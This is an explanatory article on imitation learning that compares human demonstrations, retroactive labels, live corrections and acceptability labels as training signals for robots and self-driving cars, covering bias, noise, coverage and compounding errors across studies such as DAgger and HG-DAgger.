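# How demonstrations and corrections from human overseers differ in bias and noise as training signals for learned agents

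## What do demonstrations, corrections and action mismatches tell a learning agent?

In imitation learning, a system learns a skill from a teacher who already has it. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) defines it as methods that use a teacher's input as the source of knowledge for training systems that make decisions in sequence. Each decision such a system makes affects the situation it faces next. A car that steers badly now faces a different stretch of road a second later, whereas a program that sorts photographs gets the same next photograph whether or not it sorted the last one correctly. The teacher is usually a person but can also be another program, such as a planner that is too slow to run in the car itself. The paper warns that human teachers can be inconsistent and make mistakes.

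People teach robots both by demonstrating tasks and by correcting mistakes, often one after the other. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes training on recorded human demonstrations as a standard approach for robot policies. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot learned from human demonstrations to fold a box and hang up a jacket. An operator then corrected its errors while it worked, producing 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds, with retraining after each round.

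An agent is a learned system that observes a situation and chooses actions one after another. The situation at one step is the state, and the agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The overseer is the person who demonstrates, watches or corrects. Papers also call this person an expert, oracle, supervisor or teacher.

### A car that cannot recognise an ambulance

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car confidently keeps going near an ambulance when it should pull over and stop. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) explains that the car lacks the sensors to tell an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car.

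The overseer in this example can distinguish two states that look the same to the agent. More practice in the simulator cannot help, because the agent has no feature that would let it act differently in each. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot as an agent-perceived state that corresponds to at least one real situation where the agent's action is unacceptable. "Large white vehicle close by" is therefore a blind spot if the agent keeps driving, even though that is correct nearly every time.

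### Who drives, and what the overseer asserts

In a driving demonstration, the overseer drives the whole way while the agent records the action taken in each state. The record therefore contains only states that the overseer's own driving led to. When an ambulance appears and the overseer pulls over, the record pairs that state with pulling over. It doesn't show whether other actions would have been just as good, or how the overseer would judge what the agent would have done.

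The simplest way to use such a record is behaviour cloning. It trains a model by ordinary supervised learning to predict the overseer's action from the recorded state. A well-known weakness of this method is covariate shift, in which the agent's own errors carry it into states that the demonstrator rarely visited, where further errors are more likely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car that brakes once by mistake and then goes on braking.

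In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A policy cloned from demonstrations acts, and the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches. The procedure adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the full dataset, and repeats the cycle. Over the rounds, the dataset comes to include the situations that the agent gets itself into. In the original experiments, a human expert supplied the steering for a racing game, while a near-optimal planner supplied the moves for Super Mario Bros.

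A retroactive label is an action that a person names afterwards, from a recording. The agent has control throughout, so the labels fall on the states the agent reaches, including some that no competent driver would ever be in. Each label is the overseer's claim about what they would have done had they been driving at that moment. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* that the overseer must predict how the world would respond, because they never see the effect of the action they suggest. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the expert in DAgger was usually another algorithm, since labelling every state would be too much work for a person, at least in robotics.

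A correction splits control between the two parties. In the version that Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) call *HG-DAgger*, the agent drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The human then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles: turning a steering wheel took control away from the agent, and pressing a button gave it back. They began with 10,000 labels from demonstrations and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Formally, with *x* for the full state and *o* for the agent's observation of it, the action that the car carries out is

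g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o),

where π_H is the human's policy, π_N is the agent's, and g(x) equals 1 when the human considers the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. Only the moments with g(x) = 1 enter the training data, as pairs of *o* and π_H(x). The human has chosen the action by looking at *x*, but the agent learns to attach it to *o*. In the ambulance case that means attaching "pull over" to the sight of a large white car.

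An overseer who takes the wheel indicates that the agent's behaviour had become unacceptable, and by steering also indicates that a particular other action is better. The overseer can be right about the first and wrong about the second, as when someone rightly sees that the car is in trouble and then swerves too hard. Doing nothing may also convey a judgement. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, count the agent's behaviour as good enough for as long as the human leaves it alone, even where the human would have acted differently. This interpretation assumes that the human is watching.

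*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) distinguishes absolute corrections, in which the teacher supplies the action to execute, from relative corrections, in which the teacher indicates a direction of change. The learner turns a relative correction into a target action by the rule a_h = a_r + e·h, where a_r is the robot's action, h is the teacher's signal and e is a small number that the designer fixes in advance. A teacher who signals "further right" therefore gives the direction, but the size of the change depends partly on the designer's choice of e.

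Recording action mismatches takes no extra effort from the overseer. While the overseer demonstrates, the agent works out what it would have done in each state and marks where the two actions differ. The overseer controls the car and so determines which states it visits. Nobody judges the agent's action, and the overseer may not even know what it was. Suppose the overseer overtakes a slow lorry where the agent would have stayed behind it. Both choices are fine, yet the agent records a mismatch, just as it does when the overseer pulls over for an ambulance and the agent would have carried on. Treating every mismatch as an error is therefore a guess, and it is less reliable in states that allow more acceptable actions.

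An acceptability label removes the guess because the overseer says directly whether an action is acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write it as a function A(s, a), which equals 0 if action *a* is acceptable in the real state *s* and 1 if it is not. The 2025 survey of dexterous manipulation calls this kind of signal evaluative feedback, which is about how well the agent is doing, as opposed to corrective feedback, which is about how to improve. A person can give it without being able to perform the task. An experimenter can request it for states drawn at random, for states on the agent's own route, or for the mismatches that a demonstration has turned up. The label does depend on the overseer's standard, though. Two honest people can label the same action differently if one accepts only the best action and the other rejects only seriously bad ones.

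### Missing feedback and wrong feedback

For any of these signals, we can ask which states receive feedback and how often the feedback is wrong. An overseer with perfect judgement could still give no feedback about ambulances because they never meet one, while another may meet one every day and respond badly each time. Collecting more data helps with only some of these problems.

Suppose the correct response to the ambulance is to steer ten degrees to the right. One overseer is correct on average but has an unsteady hand, so a single recorded angle is typically off by four degrees. This error is noise, meaning that it varies from one piece of feedback to the next. Averaging *n* independent recordings divides the typical error by the square root of *n*, which reduces it to one degree after 16 recordings and 0.2 degrees after 400. Laskey and colleagues saw this benefit in a simulation with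 100 small grid worlds, where they replaced the supervisor's label with a random one 30% of the time. Learning took more data than with clean labels, but the policies still converged to the supervisor's expected performance.

Suppose another overseer has an equally unsteady hand but also steers three degrees too far every time, perhaps from noticing the siren late and hurrying. This constant error is bias. The expected squared error of the average is the square of the bias plus the noise term, here 9 + 16/n. Its square root is 5 degrees for a single recording, about 3.2 for 16 and 3.0 for 400, and more recordings never bring it below three. The average settles at thirteen degrees and seems more trustworthy to the learner as recordings accumulate.

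Coverage bias concerns the choice of states, and it can do damage even when every label is correct. Suppose the car spends 80% of its time in states that the overseer's drives also pass through and 20% in states they never reach, such as halfway onto the hard shoulder. If the agent's action is unacceptable in 2% of the familiar states and 30% of the others, the true rate of unacceptable actions is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%. An estimate from the overseer's drives will approach 2% instead, and adding more drives won't correct it.

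Survey researchers know the same effect from opinion polling. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official figures from 2021. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, did not use a probability sample, and its estimates were off by 37% on average. A designed survey about a tenth of the size was off by 14%. A large unrepresentative sample also tends to produce a narrower confidence interval, so the worse estimate can look more precise.

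The ambulance adds a complication, because a label can be right about the road but misleading about what the agent sees. Matheson describes a car that behaves acceptably nine times out of ten in what looks to it like a single situation. Each label is true, but a majority vote would mark the situation as safe. Averaging more labels gives a better estimate of the 10% failure rate, but one real failure is enough to make the state a blind spot, so a majority vote is the wrong test. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this state representation noise. If the overseer judges correctly, a single "unacceptable" label shows that the state is a blind spot, while a run of "acceptable" labels does not rule that out. If one white vehicle in ten is an ambulance and encounters are independent, the chance of meeting no ambulance is about 35% over ten encounters and about 12% over twenty. For an overseer whose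 route never passes an ambulance, that chance stays at 100% however long the drive, and state representation noise has become coverage bias.

The table gives the expected answers to the two questions for each signal. These answers follow from the definitions and still need testing. All five signals also share the problem that different states can look alike to the agent.

| Signal | States likely to receive feedback | Where the feedback is likely to be wrong |
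|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Those on the overseer's own route; few that follow from the agent's mistakes | Slips and habits in the overseer's own actions |
| Retroactive label | Those the agent reaches, including useless ones | Actions named without control of the agent or sight of the result |
| Correction | Those the agent reaches up to the takeover, then the overseer's way back | Late, missed or needless takeovers; overcorrection |
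| Action mismatch | The same as for the demonstration it comes from | Acceptable differences that the learner counts as errors |
| Acceptability label | Whichever states someone puts to the overseer | Misjudged actions; standards that differ between overseers |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues made a similar table, in which corrections have a coverage problem but not the false alarms that action mismatches produce. Their overseer was a program with access to the value of every action, so it never missed an error or reacted late. Kelly and colleagues, who worked with human drivers, restrict their method to settings where the person can quickly identify and react to an unsafe situation.

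## What do demonstrations leave out or get wrong?

Demonstrations by a competent overseer rarely show how to recover from a mistake, which leaves behaviour cloning vulnerable to covariate shift. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

### From one mistake to a lost run

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the cloned policy picks a different action from the overseer in a fraction e of the states on the overseer's own runs. The bound then follows from a four-part argument.

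1. Until its first mistake, the agent does what the overseer would have done, so it stays in states like those in the record.
2. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates at all T steps, which is eT.
3. After a mistake, it may be in states that no demonstration shows. Nothing in its training limits its errors there, so at worst every later step costs 1.
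4. Each of the T steps therefore has a chance of at most eT of costing up to 1 more than the overseer's step would have. Over the whole run, the extra cost is at most T × eT, or eT².

For e = 0.01 and T = 100 the bound is 100, the most an agent can lose in a run of 100 steps. A policy can reach this bound. An agent that always gets the first step wrong but copies the overseer at the other 99 has an error rate of 1%, and it loses the entire run if it cannot recover. Mistakes spread evenly over the run do less harm. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the agent goes wrong somewhere in 63% of runs and loses about 37 steps on average. At the same error rate it would lose only about 0.5 steps in a ten-step run, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about seventy times as large.

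In DAgger, the labels fall on the states the agent itself reaches, where its error rate is e. Ross and colleagues consider a run in which the agent acts for the first few steps and the overseer finishes. Letting the agent act for one more step changes the outcome only if its action at that step differs from the overseer's. Such an action adds at most u to the total cost if the overseer takes over straight afterwards. Going from a run by the overseer to a run by the agent takes T of these one-step changes, which together add at most u × e × T. With the same numbers and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1. If the overseer needs five costly steps to correct a mistake, u is 5 and the extra cost is at most 5. If a single mistake ruins the run, u is 100 and the advantage over behaviour cloning disappears.

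The two calculations use the same symbol for two different error rates. An agent that strays meets more varied states than a careful driver does, so reaching 1% error on its own states may take a better model and many more labels. The second calculation also assumes that the overseer labels those unfamiliar states correctly.

### When more demonstrations are enough

The quadratic bound treats e as fixed, but more data and a more flexible model may reduce e towards zero. Spencer and colleagues classify problems by whether this can happen. In their "easy" regime, the agent's model can represent the overseer's policy exactly, and plain behaviour cloning works with enough data. In the "hard" regime, the model cannot represent that policy exactly, and the agent also reaches states that the overseer never visits. Only further labels from the overseer can then reduce total error to the order of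 eT.

Spencer and colleagues place a "Goldilocks" regime between the two, in which the model still cannot copy the overseer exactly but the overseer visits every state at least occasionally. If the agent visits no state more than C times as often as the overseer does, the extra loss from behaviour cloning is at most C × u × e × T or eT², whichever is smaller. In the example above, C = 10 and u = 1 would give 10. They reduce this loss further by giving more weight to the recorded states that the agent visits often, which requires a simulator but no new labels.

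They suspected that many real tasks belong in this middle regime, and complained that the simulated benchmarks of the time did not. Given 25 demonstrations from a trained program, behaviour cloning matched the program's score of 500 at balancing a pole, and scored 3,258 to the program's 3,554 with a hopping robot. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that behaviour cloning will do well on tasks where mistakes compound.

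Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that in the easy regime a longer task need not require more demonstrations. They trained with the log loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the overseer's action. A simplified case shows why length may not matter. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of which is the overseer's, and we discard every candidate that disagrees with any of 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that departs from the overseer somewhere in 2% of runs has about two chances in a billion of surviving, so the chance that any such candidate survives is below 0.2%. This calculation counts whole runs, so the result is the same whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

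The result depends on three conditions. First, the overseer's policy must be among the candidates, which excludes the car that cannot recognise an ambulance. Second, the most that one run can gain or lose must not grow with the run's length, T. If every step can earn its own reward, the loss grows in proportion to T. Third, the agent must use one rule throughout, because learning a separate rule for each step makes the loss grow with length again. Where these conditions hold, labels on the agent's own states have no general advantage over demonstrations. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policies did no worse on longer runs.

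### Steering angles and other continuous actions

An agent that picks a steering angle is always slightly off from the overseer's choice, while one that picks from a short list of moves can match the overseer exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The learner cannot imitate the expert well in both, because what stabilises one system destabilises the other.

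The proof covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone and produces a smooth policy based only on the current state, with at most simple random noise. More complicated policies can avoid the problem, and so can simple behaviour cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. When the system is unstable and the demonstrations lack that spread, Simchowitz and colleagues found no way for any learning method to avoid it.

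*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that don't require repeatedly going back to the expert. In stable systems, the agent can use action chunking, which means predicting a short sequence of actions and carrying it out before observing again. In other systems, the remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the record includes small recoveries that more clean runs would not supply. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert in rounds.

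Designers can also round continuous actions to a fixed set of values, as many robot controllers built like language models do. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the performance loss from rounding grows only polynomially with task length if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

### Slips that change the rest of the run

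These results all assume the overseer's actions are correct. Random errors in separate labels average out, but an error during a demonstration also changes which states come next.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a demonstrator who follows a good policy most of the time but slips with a fixed probability at each step. If that probability is 1%, 37% of 100-step runs contain no slips, but at 10% only about one run in 38,000 is free of them. The paper proves that when the demonstrator averages about one slip or more per run, the number of recorded runs needed to match the good policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the learner knows the slip rate. More demonstrations would solve the problem in principle, but in the worst case the learner would need more than anyone could collect.

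The same unreliable expert is much more useful for labelling the agent's own states. A wrong label then spoils one data point without changing the rest of the run, so the errors average out. Sriraman and colleagues found that when the noise is known, the number of runs needed grows at most with roughly the square of the task's length. In their experiments with language models on arithmetic and school mathematics, training on a noisy teacher's judgements of the student's own output clearly beat training on the teacher's output.

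### Controls that leave their mark

A person who knows exactly what a robot should do still has to get the robot to do it. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) compared three ways of controlling a robot arm: guiding it by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a SpaceMouse, a desktop device that sets the arm's direction and speed. One demonstrator used each method to record 100 runs of each of three tasks. Li and colleagues then trained a separate policy on each set of recordings and tested each policy 20 times.

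Hand-guiding produced the best policies for opening a drawer and for turning over a glass. It did worse at pressing a pump bottle of hand sanitiser, because the recorded arm positions do not show how hard the person pushed. Combining a few hand-guided runs with virtual-reality runs gave policies that performed 20% better on average than those trained on one method alone. With one demonstrator and only 20 trials per policy, small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

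These errors are mostly bias. Li and colleagues note that joystick-style controls make straight lines easy, so a thousand more joystick runs would have the same bias toward straight lines. Runs recorded with another device have different errors, which may be why the mixture helped.

Other comparisons evaluate only the demonstrations themselves. In *Static Is Not Enough* (2026), people using a virtual-reality controller succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts and finished faster than people using a SpaceMouse, in tasks with and without fast motion. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares hand-guiding, a joystick and hand gestures by whether the robot can replay the recorded motion. A recording that replays successfully can still be poor training data, because replaying it does not require the robot to handle anything new.

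### Several good drivers in one dataset

Suppose half the drivers in a dataset avoid an obstacle by steering ten degrees to the left and the other half by steering ten degrees to the right. Every demonstration is correct, but a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is straight into the obstacle. Data from more drivers will only bring its prediction closer to that average. A model that predicts a distribution over actions can represent both choices separately.

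Demonstrators differ in skill as well as style. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats each demonstrator as a blend of the same good and poor behaviour in unknown proportions, and tries to recover the good part. A simpler approach is to discard the lowest-quality demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites an older result from the RoboMimic benchmark, where doing this to a dataset by several people significantly improved the trained policy.

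More recent experiments show the limits of that approach. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that poor demonstrations seemed to harm a policy trained to move a real robot in a figure of eight. In a task called TuckBox, though, selecting the demonstrations that people considered better made the policy worse, because those runs used a strategy that proved brittle when the robot tried it. Ranking demonstrators by skill also does not help in the obstacle example, where neither group is worse than the other.

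### Reasons the agent cannot see

Demonstrators can act on information the agent lacks, as when a driver pulls over for an ambulance that the car does not perceive. *RAIL* (2026) tested how much this hidden information harms imitation. Four methods, including behaviour cloning and DAgger, failed in four simulated environments where the teacher saw more than the student. When the students received the same information as the teacher, all four methods matched or came close to the teacher's performance. DAgger's failure without that information shows that labels on the agent's own states do not help an agent that cannot see the reason for them.

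Demonstrators also act on what they remember, which the current observation may not show. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, examined 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They could predict a person's action better from the observation ten steps earlier than from the current one. If people had acted only on the current state, the current observation should have been at least as useful.

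One of the tasks, opening a drawer, shows how this can happen. On reaching the handle, people pause for several steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of their grip. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current observation alone doesn't indicate when to pull. A policy based only on that observation learns to wait or pull, each with some probability. Across all 90 tasks, policies succeeded 68.9% of the time when based on the current observation and 94.0% when based on an observation from a fixed number of steps earlier.

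Pauses and other uses of memory explain only part of that gap. Action chunking also acts on older observations, and Lazzati and colleagues found that its benefit in a task had little relation to how much people relied on the past in that task. They argue that an older observation also helps because, when it was made, the agent had had less time to drift from the demonstrated states.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why robots do better when they carry out several actions before looking again, and attributed this more to memory than to compounding errors. In a simulated furniture task, replacing the expert with a program that used only the current state affected this pattern far more than adding corrections to limit compounding errors. Once the agent could see enough of the past, looking again at every step worked best. Zhang and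 colleagues had found long action sequences useful even with an expert that used no memory, but Zeng and colleagues suggest this could be due to a small training set or an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. How much of the failure comes from memory and how much from compounding errors probably depends on the task and the amount of data.

Better sensors or a longer memory can supply what the agent's observations leave out, but more demonstrations of the same kind cannot. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) instead hides information from the demonstrator, such as the shape of the hole in a peg-insertion task or part of the view in a maze game. The demonstrators then had to explore, and policies cloned from them did better on unseen tasks. The right amount of masking varies by task, and demonstrators who see too little may act almost at random.

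### Driving as people do, or as they want

A demonstration can be free of slips and fully visible to the agent, yet still show something the demonstrator does not want. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. In the first session, the students drove a 9.6-mile route as they normally would. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car handled four of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that their own driving was included, and they changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded motion to make that driving harder to recognise.

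Nine of the 15 drivers preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one situation. Overall, people chose significantly more defensive driving than their own (p = 0.012). Depending on the situation, between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style, and between 80% and 93% preferred whichever style they believed was closest to theirs. The correlation between preferred style and believed own style was 0.86, but the correlation between believed and actual own style was only 0.40.

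The study is small, and nearly all the participants were between 18 and 24. The main test also treated about 60 choices by 15 people as separate data points, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Only two of the four situations showed a significant difference when tested separately. In another situation, with a slow car ahead, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Participants could only pick the best of four styles, so the experiment did not establish what they would have liked most. The simulator also did not move, which may distort how fast a ride feels.

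Even so, the finding points to an error that more demonstrations would not remove. With a thousand more drives by the same student, an agent would more exactly copy a style that the student may not want as a passenger. Habits that most drivers share pose the same problem. If nearly everyone in a dataset rolls through stop signs, an agent that imitates them well will too, and recruiting more drivers will not make the habit rarer. Asking people to demonstrate the style they would like may not work either, since many of these students already believed that they drove that way. Basu and colleagues concluded that a car would also need other kinds of guidance from its user.

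## Are people's corrections more accurate than their demonstrations?

The few studies that compare the two directly suggest that people's corrections are less accurate. But corrections cover situations that demonstrations miss, so they can train a better policy even when the individual actions are worse. Results also depend on whether people take control of the robot or only name the action it should have taken.

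### Labelling a robot's mistakes from a video

Laskey and colleagues asked ten students at UC Berkeley to teach a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster on a table. The arm could rotate at its base and extend or retract. An attempt succeeded if the centre of at least one object ended up 10 cm or more from the centres of all the others. The students knew robotics but not the learning methods being compared.

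Each student first recorded 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, in an order that varied between students. To label a run, a student watched a replay at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved, while an overlay showed the size of the movement. Each student's data was used to train two policies, one on 60 demonstrations and the other on 20 demonstrations and the 40 labelled runs. In 30 tests of each policy, those trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on labelled runs.

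The labelled runs may have been harder to learn from, because a partly trained robot often got into positions where it would have to back up or change direction sharply. Laskey and colleagues tested each policy on ten runs held back from its own dataset. Policies trained with retroactive labels missed the student's action by 3.4 mm and 0.014 radians on average, compared with 2.1 mm and 0.009 radians for demonstrations. They describe these differences as significant, but the differences are only about 1.3 and 1.6 times their standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. Inconsistent labels would also raise the error, because they make the student's action harder to predict.

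A follow-up with five of the students tested the labels more directly. Each student gave five demonstrations with the controller, then tried to reproduce the same movements through the labelling interface. The states were the same for both methods, and the students had already chosen an action in each. Even so, the correlation between the two sets of actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. Squared, these correlations mean that the two sets shared 36% of their variation for rotation and about 5% for translation.

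A low correlation doesn't show whether the labels or the students' actions with the controller were wrong, since people are unsteady when using a controller too. Correlation also fails to detect some biases. For example, a student who always indicated exactly twice the right distance would have a correlation of 1. However, many of these labels were clearly poor records of what the students did when they had control.

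### How correct labels can lead to the wrong policy

Labels on the agent's own states can cause trouble even when the overseer never makes a mistake. Laskey and colleagues used a program that knew the best move as the overseer in 100 grid worlds. Each world had 15 by 15 squares, one goal and scattered penalties, and the robot slipped in an unintended direction 16% of the time. A simple linear model, which could not represent the program's policy, learned better from labels on the robot's own states than from demonstrations, though it did not match the program with either. With more expressive decision trees, up to 100 levels deep, that advantage disappeared, and both methods reached the program's performance at the same rate.

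Another simulation favoured demonstrations. A robot had to move to a goal in a region where its mass was 1, but its own mistakes carried it into a region where its mass was 4 and the best rule for pushing it was different. The robot could learn only one linear rule. When trained on corrections, it failed to match the overseer because it had to fit both regions at once. The demonstrations stayed in the first region, so a robot trained on them had to fit only that region.

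Laskey and colleagues then proved that corrective labelling can settle permanently on the wrong policy. In their example, an agent moves through a tree by going left or right three times, and its model can learn only "always left" or "always right". The overseer goes left at the first step, then keeps going left in the left half of the tree and right in the right half. An agent that chooses left at the first step lands in the right half a quarter of the time by chance, while one that chooses right always lands there.

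"Always left" is the better policy. It agrees with the overseer throughout the left half and disagrees twice in the right half, for an average of 0.5 disagreements per run. "Always right" disagrees once in every run, at the start.

An agent that learns from demonstrations takes the majority vote of the overseer's moves. Three-quarters of the demonstrations go left, left, left, and the rest go left, right, right. Each demonstration therefore averages 2.5 lefts and 0.5 rights, so with enough demonstrations the agent is certain to learn "always left".

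Now suppose the agent starts with a single demonstration and then switches to DAgger. There is a 25% chance that the demonstration goes left, right, right, in which case the agent learns "always right" and its next run enters the right half. The overseer correctly labels the three states left, right, right, which adds two labels for right and one for left. Every later run adds the same labels, so the agent never changes its policy, however many labels it receives.

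With ten initial demonstrations, the chance of starting on the wrong policy falls to about 0.04%, though adding more never brings it to zero. The example does not contradict the guarantee that Ross and colleagues gave for DAgger, which compares the agent with the best available policy on the states it has collected. On those states, "always right" matches the overseer's choice two times out of three, and "always left" matches it once. A model that could learn a different action for each state would solve the problem, although it might need more data. The agent could also choose actions by their long-term reward, if it had that information.

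### Taking over while the robot moves

Kelly and colleagues argue that retroactive labels are worse because people need to see the effects of their actions to control a system well. Some versions of DAgger do carry out the expert's action part of the time, using a weighted coin toss at each step to choose between expert and agent. A driver whose steering works only some of the time may feel that the car lags. Pilots who sense that they have lost some control often respond too strongly, and Kelly and colleagues expected drivers to overcorrect in a similar way.

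In simulation, Kelly and colleagues compared full takeovers with DAgger and with behaviour cloning from further demonstrations, giving each method nearly the same number of human labels. Takeovers reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than either. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when random switching gave the driver control only about half the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that apparent lag made the labels worse, but they didn't measure label quality. On the real car, the policy trained with takeovers had no collisions or road departures. DAgger had one of each, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. They caution that these tests were too few to be conclusive.

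Live corrections have also worked well for robot arms. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, had people supervise a simulated arm over the internet and take control of it by smartphone. The arm had to insert a rod into a hole or load a pod into a coffee machine. For several operators, policies trained on the resulting data did better than policies trained on the same number of samples from full demonstrations. Labelling recordings would have been laborious, because a 30-second run at 20 actions per second needs 600 labels.

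These comparisons measure how useful the data is, not how accurate each action is. People tended to take over just before a step that needed precision, such as lining up the coffee pod. A slightly clumsy action there could teach the robot more than another perfect action in open space.

Live takeovers can also make a policy worse. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) retrained robots with corrections from 14 people, most of whom had little or no experience of controlling a robot arm. In one task, the robot had to scoop almonds into a bag without spilling any. After each of two rounds of training on the novices' full takeovers, it failed all 20 attempts. With takeovers by two of the researchers, its success rate was 15% after five rounds. On a second task, putting a can in a cupboard, its success rate reached 40% with the researchers' takeovers.

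Smith and colleagues got better results by blending the person's action with the robot's own during a correction. With the researchers as operators, blending raised final success to 50% on the almond task and 70% on the cupboard task. It also made the changes of control 57% smoother, which suggests that a full takeover can put abrupt movements into the training data. In a simulated coffee task, the policy did worse when it learned from only the human part of the blended action, so the raw human input was apparently a poorer training label than the blend.

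The gap between novices and researchers may have causes other than skill. The researchers used a virtual-reality controller on the real robot, while the novices used a SpaceMouse. The researchers also corrected the robot over more rounds.

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) describes another way to share control, in which a person pushes on the robot's arm while its policy keeps running. The robot then learns an adjustment to that policy. This combination outperformed the alternatives on both of the paper's tasks, including versions that used full takeovers. Corrections made offline, by contrast, can lose timing information and drift away from how the robot behaves.

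### Measuring corrections by time to the goal

The human study in *Q-OIL* measured the quality of live corrections action by action. Eight people experienced in remote control each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned. They watched it through two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

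For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. They also trained an estimate of how valuable each action was. The only reward came from completing the task, and it counted for less the later it came. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ, an action that leads to the goal in *n* steps has a value proportional to γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, for example, an action 50 steps from the goal is worth about 0.61 and one 100 steps away about 0.37. Taking logarithms turns these values back into steps, which gives the score

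suboptimality(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, a*),

where n(s, a) is the number of steps to the goal after action *a* in state *s*, and a* is the reference policy's action. A score of 1 is as good as the reference, and a score of 2 means that the action doubles the time to the goal. The average was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for human demonstrations. The reference policy scores 1.00 by definition. Corrections scored worse than demonstrations for every participant.

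A second measure scores each takeover as a whole, dividing the reduction in the estimated distance to the goal by the number of steps the person was in control. An expert would score 1. If a person takes over 60 steps from the goal and stays in control for 20 steps, ending 50 steps away scores 0.5 and ending 65 steps away scores −0.25. In the study, 83.0% of correction segments scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. Backing away from a bad grip does not count as moving further from the goal if the reference policy would back away too.

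People may intend a correction only as an improvement on what the robot was doing. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald therefore treat a correction as an acceptable recovery that need not be the person's ideal behaviour. Using 876 corrections from 120 people, they found that comparing the corrected path with the one it replaced was particularly useful for inferring the person's goal.

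Even by this more modest standard, individual corrective actions in *Q-OIL* were unreliable. The human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two at random. The two findings are compatible because a takeover can improve the whole path even if many of its actions are no better than the robot's.

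### Harder states and an imperfect yardstick

The gap between 3.16 and 1.91 may arise because corrections begin in states where the robot is already in trouble, rather than because people are less accurate when they correct. People might do equally badly in those states if they were demonstrating. Suppose that a person's actions score 1.5 on average in easy states and 4 in hard ones, whichever way they are teaching. If one in six demonstration steps and two in three correction steps fall in hard states, the averages are 1.92 for demonstrations and 3.17 for corrections. These invented figures reproduce almost the whole gap with no difference in accuracy. Comparing each action with the best one in the same state accounts for distance from the goal, but not for how easy it is to make a mistake there.

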